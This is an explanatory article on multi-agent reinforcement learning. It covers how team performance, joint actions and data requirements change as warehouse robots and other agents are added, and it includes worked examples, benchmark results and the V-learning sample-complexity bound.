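# Coordinating large numbers of learning agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

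## Several learners in one environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. An agent is anything that makes observations, chooses actions and collects rewards, such as a robot in a warehouse, a unit in a strategy game or a language model that works alongside other language models. The field took its learning algorithms from single-agent reinforcement learning and much of its vocabulary from game theory. Its central difficulty is that each agent's reward depends on the actions of other agents that are still learning. Much of the research concerns how that difficulty grows with the number of agents, n.

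### One learner

A robot works alone in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of cells. At each time step the environment has a state $s$, which consists of the robot's position and heading, the positions of the shelves, and the parcel a customer has ordered. The robot chooses an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the robot receives a numerical reward $r$ (say 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise). The robot's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for one learner.

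The robot tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery ten steps away is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ now, so shorter routes give higher returns. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the robot can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

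Q-learning, the best-known method, estimates the Q-values of the best policy from experience. After each step it forms a fresh estimate $y$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\, y.$$

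The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 0, the step earns nothing, the best next action is worth 0.8, and the discount factor is 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$. Over many trips, the value of a delivery spreads backwards along the route that leads to it.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. Most also train a critic, a learned estimate of future reward used to judge actions during training. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes that action more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, is the most common version in MARL.

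### Adding the others

An MDP has room for only one learner. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this a "solipsistic view": other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman's remedy was to borrow the Markov game (or stochastic game) from game theory. It is a tuple

$$\langle \mathbb{I}, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \gamma \rangle.$$

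Here $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ agents, $S$ is the set of states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. All agents choose at the same time, and their choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$. The transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability that $s'$ follows $s$ under that joint action, and $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward to agent $i$. When $n = 1$, the model is an MDP.

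The agents' rewards determine what kind of game they play. Agents that all have the same reward function are a team, and two agents with exactly opposite rewards are adversaries. Mixed settings fall between these cases. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) describes them as settings where interests may align at one moment and conflict at another. Designers of teams often settle for one shared reward because they can score the team's result but have no good way to score each member's contribution.

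When several agents act in one environment, the value of a policy depends on the policies of the others. Littman showed this with a two-player soccer game on a grid of four by five cells. Ordinary Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner, produced a policy that won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze that policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy never scored. Policies from Littman's own algorithm, which plans for the worst possible opponent, still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. The same dependence holds in a team. A robot that always gives way at crossings works well with one that never does, but very badly with a copy of itself.

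### A warehouse with n robots

With more robots, the warehouse becomes a team problem. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) released a simulator of this kind, the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), which has become a common test. In RWARE, n robots move about a grid, fetch requested shelves, bring them to a workstation and carry them back. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five actions for each robot: do nothing, go forward, rotate left, rotate right, and pick up or drop a shelf. In the 2020 version, every robot receives the same reward, which the team earns only for completed deliveries.

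In simplified form, the task has n robots with five moves each, and the whole team receives a reward of 1 for every parcel delivered. Four robots already have $5^4 = 625$ joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. The reward is also sparse, because a robot has to find the right shelf, lift it and steer it to the right cell before any robot learns that any of those moves was useful. Each robot observes only the three-by-three patch of cells around it, so two robots entering a narrow aisle from opposite ends may not notice each other until they are in adjacent cells.

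### What one robot can see

A Markov game lets every agent observe the whole state, which does not fit robots with a three-by-three view. The standard model for a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as $\langle \mathbb{I}, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$, with these parts:

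| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the set of n agents | the robots |
| $S$ | the states, with a starting distribution $b_0$ | all positions and headings, all shelves, all open orders |
| $A_i$ | the actions of agent $i$ | the five moves |
| $T$ | probability of the next state, given state and joint action | who moves where, who blocks whom |
| $R$ | one reward for the whole team, given state and joint action | 1 per parcel delivered |
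| $O_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | possible contents of its three-by-three patch |
| $O$ | probability of a joint observation, given the joint action and the state it leads to | what lies in each patch after the move |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | the horizon, or number of steps | the length of a shift |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor | as for one robot |

Because a single glimpse says little, agent $i$ bases its choice on its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations. (A robot in the middle of an empty aisle needs its memory to know which end it came from.) The joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

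$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in \mathbb{I}} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

This formula defines "decentralised". Robot 3 may choose at random, but its probabilities depend only on $h_3$, so it cannot base its choice on what robot 5 sees. The team seeks the joint policy with the highest expected return from the start. Evaluating a joint policy requires averaging over every state consistent with all the robots' observations, and no single robot has the information to do this.

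Partial views make the problem far harder. Amato illustrates this by counting policies. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories over three steps, and so $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Two such agents have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ joint policies, and with one more step they have over a billion. If all agents could observe the full state, a designer could solve the problem as one big MDP and give each agent its own part of the plan, since every agent would know which part applied. This doesn't work when agents have separate histories, and practical methods produce good policies that are not provably optimal.

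### Three ways to train and act

A designer has two separate choices to make: what each agent may use when it acts, and what the learning algorithm may use when it updates the policies. (Rewards, for instance, go only to the algorithm. A trained robot needs none in order to run.) The common combinations are these:

| | Used for acting | Used for learning | Cost as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | own history | own history and actions, plus the reward | roughly in line with n |
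| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | own history | all histories and actions, the reward, often the true state | acting stays cheap; the inputs to training grow with n |
| Fully centralised | all histories | all histories and actions, plus the reward | joint actions and observations grow exponentially; robots must communicate at every step |

In independent learning, each robot runs a single-agent algorithm as if it were alone, for example Q-learning on its own $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Its estimates still depend on the other robots, because they average over what those robots did during training. Robot 3's estimate for "go forward into the crossing", for example, reflects how often another robot was crossing. Each robot would face an ordinary single-agent problem if the others had fixed policies, but they are learning too, which makes the environment non-stationary. Independent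 learning is the only choice when robots must learn on the job, with no simulator and no channel for pooling data.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) trains the robots in a separate phase, usually in simulation, where the algorithm can use information that the robots will lack once deployed. One family of methods trains a critic on every robot's information and uses it to improve policies that depend only on local histories. Another, value decomposition, writes the team's value as a function of one value per robot, so that each robot can maximise its own. The central parts are not used after deployment. Training becomes more demanding as the team grows, because a critic that takes in every robot's observation has ten times as much input with forty robots as with four.

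The fully centralised approach treats the team as one agent. It can coordinate best, since each move can depend on everything that any robot observes, but it is also the first to be limited by the exponential growth in joint actions. Choosing the moves one robot at a time, each conditional on those already chosen, means adding the numbers of options rather than multiplying them. For four robots with five moves each, this leaves 20 options to consider instead of 625. But because each move depends on other robots' choices, the robots need a central controller or constant communication. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) describes an intermediate approach, which centralises control within groups of warehouse robots and coordinates the groups in a distributed way. In the paper's simulations,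 communication grew more slowly with team size.

The boundary between independent learning and CTDE is less clear than the table suggests because of parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights. Sharing weights in training is, strictly, a form of centralisation, yet the standard versions of "independent PPO" do it, including those behind its most impressive results. Robots that share a network can still behave differently, because they have different histories and usually receive an index number as an extra input.

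Whether the extra information in CTDE helps is also less clear than the method's popularity implies. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) summarises the literature as a trade-off: centrally coupled methods coordinate small and medium teams well but struggle as n rises, while independent learners scale but coordinate loosely. Amato, however, points to a proof by Peshkin and colleagues (2000) that independent policy-gradient learners follow the same gradient as a centralised learner of the same policies, provided all agents update at the same time on the same episodes. The gradient of the team's return then splits into one piece per agent, and each agent can follow its piece using only its own history, its own actions and the shared reward. Later experiments have often found independent learners and centralised critics about equal, and sometimes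 the centralised critic worse. The proof guarantees only a local optimum, though, and independent Q-learning has no comparable guarantee. Head-to-head results also need some caution, because they partly reflect tuning. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) found QMIX, a value-decomposition method, ahead of independent PPO and a centralised-critic method, but also found that default settings fail on warehouse tasks with sparse rewards.

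### Early work

Research on multi-agent reinforcement learning has compared learning alone with learning together from the start. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid, and compared hunters that learned separately with hunters that shared sensations, episodes or whole policies. Sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but led to the same final performance. When a capture took two hunters, those that could sense their partners learned slowly at first but eventually reached a level that independent hunters never did. Tan also noted that the state space can grow exponentially with the number of partners an agent must sense. Claus and Boutilier (1998) named the two approaches independent learners and joint-action learners. Deep neural networks came into wide use in the field around 2016, and Amato recounts that single-agent methods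 did not carry over unchanged. That year, Foerster and colleagues got better results by turning off experience replay, which stabilises a single deep Q-learner by reusing stored past experience. Tampuu and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks in 2017, the value-decomposition methods VDN and QMIX followed in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 AlphaStar played StarCraft with one centralised agent controlling every unit.

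### Before, during and after training

Researchers say that a method "scales" or "adapts" in three quite different situations.

One way to study the effect of team size is to train teams of different sizes from scratch, keeping each team's members the same throughout training. For example, an experiment could train four delivery robots and, separately, forty, then compare the resources used for training and the parcels delivered per robot.

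Another difficulty is that, although the team may stay at forty robots throughout training, each robot faces thirty-nine others whose behaviour shifts with every update. This happens even with two robots, and it can disrupt learning that would succeed if the other robots' behaviour stayed fixed.

Conditions can also change after training, when the policies are already in use. The operator may add six robots, replace half the fleet with another supplier's machines, or move the shelves. What the operator is allowed to do in response matters a good deal. Hu and colleagues distinguish reusing the policy as it is (zero-shot), giving it information about the new situation without changing its weights, fine-tuning it on new experience, and retraining from scratch. Retraining is a useful baseline, but its success is not evidence that the old policy adapted.

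Success in one of these situations does not guarantee success in another. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained policies with four warehouse robots and then ran them with different numbers. Independent PPO trained well enough with four, but its performance fell quickly as robots were added because they collided more often. Another method made more deliveries with the larger teams. It trains one shared policy while an adversary controls a randomly chosen robot in each run, so the policy is trained alongside a teammate that behaves badly. With ten robots, it did better than independent PPO both when all ten ran the same policy, which tests team size alone, and when half ran a different one, which also tests unfamiliar partners.

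## How team performance changes as agents are added

An operator who doubles a warehouse fleet would like to know whether deliveries will double too. When researchers compare teams trained at different sizes and report that a method "scales", they may mean any of four things:

- Computing cost: how much processor time and memory the method needs as n grows.
- Training data: how many steps in the environment the team needs to reach a given standard.
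- Success on the task: what the whole team achieves, such as parcels delivered per shift.
- Output per agent: the team's total divided by n.

A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. In an experiment described below, training with MAPPO (PPO with a centralised critic) took 8.3 hours for five agents and 8.7 hours for nine, but the larger team lost more than twice as many turns per decision point to duplicated choices. A fair test also compares the team with other uses of the same resources, which for language-model teams usually means several independent attempts on an equal budget.

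### What one more robot adds

Adding a robot to a warehouse increases carrying capacity, but it also increases interference, the output agents lose by sharing space, tasks and equipment. When two robots meet head-on in an aisle, one has to back out and both lose time.

Duplicated choices waste effort even when nobody collides. Suppose m orders are open and each of n robots picks one at random, without knowing what the others picked. The expected number of different orders they cover is

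$$m\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^n\right].$$

With ten open orders, four robots cover 3.4 orders on average, eight cover 5.7 and sixteen cover 8.1. The total rises, but the number covered per robot falls from 0.86 to 0.71 to 0.51.

When robots deliver parcels to a shared workstation, its unloading speed caps the team's throughput. If a round trip takes a robot 40 steps and the workstation needs 5 steps to unload each parcel, n robots can deliver at most $\min(n/40,\ 1/5)$ parcels per step. Eight robots keep the workstation fully busy, and a ninth only makes the queue longer.

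Output per robot falls whenever the next robot adds less than the current average. If four robots deliver 40 parcels an hour and a fifth adds 5, the total rises to 45 while output per robot drops from 10 to 9. Adding the fifth robot is often still worthwhile, depending on what it costs.

If spare robots have somewhere to park, the most a team can deliver in total cannot fall as robots are added, because a team of eight could copy the best routine for three and leave five parked. So when a larger team delivers less than a smaller one, the robots probably failed to learn a routine that was available to them.

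### One to eight robots in a tunnel

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) uses a task in which crowding is hard to avoid. Simulated robots on a grid fetch pellets from the far end of a narrow tunnel and carry them home, much as ants excavate a nest. At each step a robot moves north, south, east or west, or stops. If it tries to enter an occupied cell, it stays where it is until it picks a free one. Before the reward terms are weighted, a robot earns 50 for picking up a pellet, 50 for delivering it and 2.5 for each step towards its current goal, and it loses 2 if it hits another robot while carrying nothing.

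Their own method, S-MADRL, starts from independent deep Q-learning and adds stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in the environment, like an ant's pheromone trail. Whenever a robot moves, it updates a virtual map at its new cell with its mode, its current action and whether it is carrying a pellet. The map also holds an occupancy value $\rho$ for each cell, which fades over time:

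$$\rho(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,\rho(t) + \beta.$$

$\alpha$ is the rate of decay and $\beta$ is the amount by which new activity reinforces the trace. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a trace that no robot renews keeps about 35% of its strength after ten steps. Each robot reads only the cells near it, so its input stays the same size however many robots there are. The map also indicates how densely robots occupy the tunnel.

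Aina and Ha also train the robots in stages. Two robots first learn together. Their policies are then frozen and a third robot is added, which learns from scratch, and this repeats until there are eight. Each added robot therefore learns alongside teammates whose policies don't change, but it requires another training run. Training one robot from scratch took about twelve hours, and the time for robots learning together grew linearly with their number.

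Aina and Ha compared S-MADRL with two independent learners and with four methods that use joint information in training. The numbers are pellets delivered per episode:

| Robots | Independent DQN | Independent A2C | MA-DQN | MA-A2C | MADDPG | MAPPO | S-MADRL | S-MADRL, per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 53 | 32 | 52 | 33 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 63 | 69 | 15 | 36 | 33 | 99 | 87 | 44 |
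| 3 | 99 | 79 | 11 | 5 | 17 | 92 | 102 | 34 |
| 4 | 73 | 49 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 57 | 115 | 29 |
| 5 | 79 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 114 | 23 |
| 6 | 43 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 22 | 105 | 18 |
| 7 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 109 | 16 |
| 8 | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 110 | 14 |

The standard methods often failed to converge beyond three or four robots. With independent DQN, three robots delivered 99 pellets but eight delivered only 35. By the parking argument, this collapse is a failure of learning. S-MADRL avoided the collapse but gained little from extra robots. Its total levelled off at four robots, and with eight, its output per robot was less than a third of what one robot delivered alone. Its best total, 115 pellets, was only 16% above the 99 that independent DQN reached with three robots and MAPPO reached with two.

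With three robots, S-MADRL divided the work equally. With four and five, the shares became unequal, and in one five-robot run two robots stayed idle while the other three worked. Aina and Ha attribute this to the density signal, which lets a robot wait at home when the tunnel is full. Low output per robot can therefore be a sign of good coordination, because resting robots keep the tunnel clear. The methods trained on joint information more often settled into having two robots work while the rest waited, which created a bottleneck at home as the team grew. The independent learners and S-MADRL tended to form two lanes, one for empty robots going in and one for loaded robots coming out.

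A separate comparison with up to five robots added the method's components one by one. Traces helped at three and four robots, but five robots still jammed until Aina and Ha also staged the training. They did not test the components separately with six to eight robots, and the rival methods had neither traces nor staged training, so it is unclear how much of the gain there comes from the traces. The totals also have no measure of spread, so a difference like 105 against 110 may mean nothing. The two comparisons don't fully agree. Independent Q-learning could not cope with three robots in the comparison with up to five, but it does very well with three in the table above.

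### Changing space, tasks and agents separately

In the tunnel, adding robots also made the space more crowded. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), a simulator that can vary one factor at a time. Every agent sees the whole state. It picks a task, travels straight to it, works there for a fixed number of steps and then picks another. Agents can pass through each other, so they never collide. When several agents pick the same task at the same moment, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose that step.

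Cardei and colleagues count interference in two ways. A conflict is a task that more than one agent picked, and forced idling is the number of agents that lost their turn as a result. Three agents that pick the same task cause one conflict and two forced idles. The researchers trained up to nine methods on nine configurations, with five random seeds each. These are the results for MAPPO in the larger configurations:

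| What changed | What stayed fixed | Tasks finished per step | Per agent | Conflicts per decision point | Forced idles per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 25×15 to 50×30 | 5 agents, 25 tasks | 0.330 → 0.174 | 0.066 → 0.035 | 0.127 → 0.089 | 0.158 → 0.107 |
| Tasks, 25 to 100 | 5 agents, 50×30 grid | 0.174 → 0.197 | 0.035 → 0.039 | 0.089 → 0.029 | 0.107 → 0.036 |
| Agents, 5 to 9 | 25 tasks, 50×30 grid | 0.174 → 0.265 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.089 → 0.181 | 0.107 → 0.241 |

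A larger grid slowed every method down. The agents spent more time travelling and made fewer choices, so conflicts were, if anything, rarer. More tasks raised the team's return. With more tasks to choose from, agents picked the same one less often at each decision point, but they made many more decisions, so the total number of conflicts generally rose.

Under every method, adding agents increased the number of tasks finished per step, but less than proportionally. With MAPPO, increasing the number of agents by 80% raised tasks finished per step by 52% and doubled conflicts per decision point. Independent Q-learning was worse at dividing the work among agents. With nine agents, an average of 0.62 were forced to idle at each decision point, up from 0.33 with five.

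Duplicated choices explain very little of the fall in output per agent, however. Each one wastes a single step for one agent, and 25 tasks allow at most 25 decision points, since every decision point assigns at least one task. Nine MAPPO agents therefore lost at most about six agent-steps per episode to duplication, out of roughly 850. A more likely cause is that there were too few tasks for nine agents. All agents start from the same place, and with nine of them each completes fewer than three tasks, so the long first trip is spread over fewer tasks. Some agents also have nothing left to do while others finish the last tasks. The experiment is good evidence that agents interfere more often as n grows, but in this simulator the interference wastes little time.

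Return is a poor guide to coordination. In a second experiment, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with an extra penalty for every agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22% for a factorised centralised Q-learner, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, but the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4% for each method. Among the 121 pairs of methods whose returns differed by at most 1%, 38 had at least a twofold difference in forced idling.

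Return can fall while the team speeds up. On a smaller grid with 12 tasks, going from three MAPPO agents to five raised the tasks finished per step from 0.408 to 0.557 but lowered the return from 512.9 to 507.4. The reward function subtracts a point per agent for each step in which that agent doesn't complete a task. Three agents needed about 29 steps, or 88 agent-steps, while five needed about 22 steps, or 108 agent-steps, so the larger team incurred more penalties. Which team is better depends on whether the operator cares more about finishing quickly or using fewer robots.

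Cardei and colleagues also ran RWARE, where robots do block one another, but only with two and four robots. In the smallest warehouse, teams trained with independent PPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode with two robots and 18.5 with four, nearly a sevenfold gain and the reverse of the pattern in the tunnel. One plausible reason is that four robots come across the first rewarded delivery sooner than two, which matters a lot when rewards are sparse. But the 95% interval around 18.5 runs from about 6 to 31, so it is unclear whether output per robot rose.

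Low interference doesn't necessarily mean good coordination. In a larger warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had only 0.16% of its forward moves blocked, compared with 2.3% for independent PPO. But MAPPO had barely learned the task, making 0.12 deliveries per episode, while independent PPO made 2.7.

### Why results are hard to compare

Many experiments change the problem along with the number of agents. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, agents on a grid must combine their strength to pick up food. Cardei and colleagues used an 8×8 grid with two food items for two agents, and a 10×10 grid with three items for three agents. When agents could see the whole grid, independent Q-learning scored 0.994 with two agents and 0.303 with three. Agents occupied about 3% of cells in both cases, but the three agents had further to walk and more food to collect, so we can't tell how much of the drop is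 due to the third agent. In the tunnel, crowding grew with every robot. A method that performs well when the space grows with the team may still lead to jams in a building of fixed size.

In some continuous-control benchmarks, the body being controlled limits the number of agents. Multi-Agent MuJoCo (MAMuJoCo) divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. Its HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, has six joints, so two agents can control three each or six agents one each. A seventh agent would need a seventh joint, and so a different robot. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual experiments on the number of agents impractical in such benchmarks. In its results, HASAC, an established method, scored 8,836 on the HalfCheetah with two agents and 8,714 with six. The scores were close because the agents controlled the same body in the same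 task.

The researchers also tested Cooperative Navigation, a task from the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) in which agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. Their method scored −23.9 with three agents and −57.9 with four, while HASAC scored −25.1 and −65.6. Scores for different team sizes are on different scales, so only the ranking of methods at a given size means much. In the standard version of the task, each extra agent brings an extra landmark, and the team loses reward for each landmark that no agent is close to. The arena also gets more crowded because it does not grow. The new method led its best rival by about 5% with three agents, which is within the spread between runs, and by 8% with four.

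Differences in training add to the problem. In the same paper, the rival methods trained for 10 million environment steps and the new one usually for 3 million, which makes its higher scores more impressive. But the new method needs more computation per step because it uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several passes through a neural network. Eight passes worked about as well as sixteen and took 22 hours of training instead of 26, while two or four did clearly worse. Every agent needs its own passes, so a larger team needs more time to compute its actions, or more memory to compute them in parallel. Li and colleagues consider teams much larger than 100 an open problem.

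A follow-up, *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of that computation with a flow policy, which turns noise into an action in a single pass. Across ten MPE and MAMuJoCo tasks, it needed up to 10.5 times fewer environment steps than earlier methods to match their performance. The method saves computation and training data, but the results are weaker evidence of how well a larger team would coordinate, because each MAMuJoCo task still involves a single body.

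### Team sizes in common benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from small teams. A 2026 survey of about 120 papers, *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* by Geng, Pateria and colleagues, lists the sizes that researchers have used:

| Benchmark | What the agents control | Agents | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | cooks in a shared kitchen | 2–3 | 400 |
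| Google Research Football | football players | 2–11 | 400–3,000 |
| MPE | particles in a plane | 2–11 | 25–100 |
| SMACv2 | StarCraft II units, with random teams and starting positions | 5–20 | 200 |
| Traffic Junction | cars at crossings | 5–20 | 20–60 |
| SMAC | StarCraft II units | 2–27 | 60–400 |
| SUMO | traffic signals | 2–100 | 60–720 |
| CityFlow | traffic signals | 16 and 2,510 | 180 |

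Researchers can set the number of agents freely in several of these benchmarks, but Geng and colleagues found few designed to test scale. They also warn against treating the number of agents as a measure of difficulty, since a small team whose members depend closely on each other can be harder to coordinate than a large one. Two cooks who need the same pot must time almost every move around each other, while two traffic signals on opposite sides of a city barely interact.

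Few results exist for very large teams. The CityFlow experiment with 2,510 signals is the only entry in the survey's list with more than 100 agents. Sable, a neural network for sequences, has since run with more than a thousand agents. Traffic suits large teams unusually well because a signal mostly affects the junctions next to it, and drivers carry the effects outwards only gradually. The CityFlow result is good evidence that training can handle the computing load, but it is little help in predicting how forty robots will perform when they share a few narrow aisles and one workstation.

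## How joint actions and data requirements grow with team size

At five moves per robot, a warehouse team soon has too many joint actions to try one by one:

| Robots | Joint actions | Each robot's own moves, added together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5^2 = 25$ | 10 |
| 10 | $5^{10} \approx 9.8$ million | 50 |
| 27 | $5^{27} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 135 |

The largest team in SMAC has 27 agents. A simulator running a million joint actions per second would need about 236,000 years to try every joint action of 27 warehouse robots once in just one state.

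This growth is a problem for any method that learns a separate value for every joint action. Suppose an algorithm keeps a table of Q-values $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ with one entry for each state and joint action. Unless the designer can assume some structure, the algorithm cannot use what happens when robot 1 moves and robot 2 waits to predict what happens when both move. It therefore has to try every joint action in every state, several times if the outcomes are random. The data it needs grows in proportion to the product of the agents' action counts, $A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n$. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call this the curse of multiagents.

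In *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) trace the growth in data requirements to estimating the whole game. A one-step game with $n$ agents and $A$ actions each has $A^n$ possible outcomes to estimate, but specifying a joint action takes only $n$ choices. An algorithm that looks for a good joint policy without estimating the whole game might therefore need far less data.

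### Nash and coarse correlated equilibria

How much data a team needs depends on what counts as success. Most theoretical work on large n aims for an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected return under the joint policy $\pi$, and $V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$ its return if it switches to $\pi_i'$ while the others carry on as before. The most that any agent could gain is

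$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \max_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right].$$

In a Nash equilibrium, the gap is zero and the agents randomize independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the gap is at most zero, but the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. An agent that deviates must commit to its alternative before seeing the signal. An $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of either kind has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

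Suppose two robots meet at a crossing, and both earn 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. "Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" is a Nash equilibrium. Tossing separate coins is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot can succeed more than 50% of the time against a partner that moves at random. If the robots share one coin, with heads for robot 1 and tails for robot 2, they succeed every time. A robot that ignored the shared coin would succeed only half the time, so this policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' moves are correlated.

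Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, but CCEs are much easier to find. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when agents' rewards can differ in arbitrary ways. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, add that finding a Nash equilibrium can also require an amount of data exponential in n. Neither obstacle applies to CCEs when the numbers of states and actions are small.

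### V-learning

V-learning avoids the table of joint actions. Every agent observes the state, but it needs to know only its own actions and rewards. Episodes last $H$ steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For every state $s$ and step $h$, each agent keeps a value $V_h(s)$, a count of its visits and a policy over its own actions. The values start at the highest possible return, $H+1-h$, and the policies start out uniform. At each step, every agent does the following:

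1. It draws an action from its policy, receives a reward $r$, observes the next state $s'$ and adds one to the visit count $t$.
2. It updates its value estimate, capped at $H+1-h$:

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\left(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

3. It passes the loss $\left(H - r - V_{h+1}(s')\right)/H$ for the chosen action to a no-regret algorithm, which returns a new policy for that state and step.

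The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks with repeated visits and keeps the values of rarely visited states high, which encourages exploration. With $H = 10$, the learning rate $\alpha_t$ is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The no-regret algorithm lets the agents learn separately. Over many visits, its average loss approaches that of the best single action in hindsight, even if an opponent picks the losses. When robot 5 changes its policy, robot 3's loss for entering a crossing changes too, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also matches the definition of a CCE, because if no robot could have done better by sticking to one fixed action, then no robot gains by deviating from the mixture of past play.

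V-learning's output is this mixture, and the final policies alone carry no such guarantee. To run it, the agents share one random seed, which picks an episode from training. At each step, the seed then picks an earlier visit to the current state, and all the agents replay the policies they had on that visit. They don't need to communicate again. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result is an ε-approximate CCE after

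$$K = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. $S$ is the number of states, $A = \max_i A_i$ is the largest number of actions available to any one agent, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm. For ten robots, the factor for actions is 5, where a table of joint actions would have 9.8 million.

Chen and colleagues analyse the most direct alternative, which samples every joint action in every state and then solves the estimated game. They also describe Q-FTRL, a 2022 algorithm that samples adaptively from each agent's point of view, and prove a lower bound that applies to any method. This table converts V-learning's episodes into steps:

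| Approach | Steps of data for an ε-approximate CCE | Factor for actions, ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sample every joint action | $H^4 S \prod_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ | 9.8 million |
| Q-FTRL | $H^4 S \sum_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ | 50 |
| V-learning | $H^6 S \max_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ | 5 |
| Lower bound for any method | $H^4 S \max_i A_i / \varepsilon^2$ | 5 |

V-learning learns from ordinary episodes, while Q-FTRL and the direct method need a simulator that can start from any state. Chen and colleagues conjecture that some algorithm can reach the lower bound, but this remains open.

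V-learning's guarantee doesn't cover behaviour during training, which matters for robots that have to do useful work while they learn. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes that methods of this kind rely on coordination or on processing after training, and that they don't bound the agents' regret while they learn. Achieving no regret throughout training with independent learners is PPAD-hard in general.

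### Large state spaces

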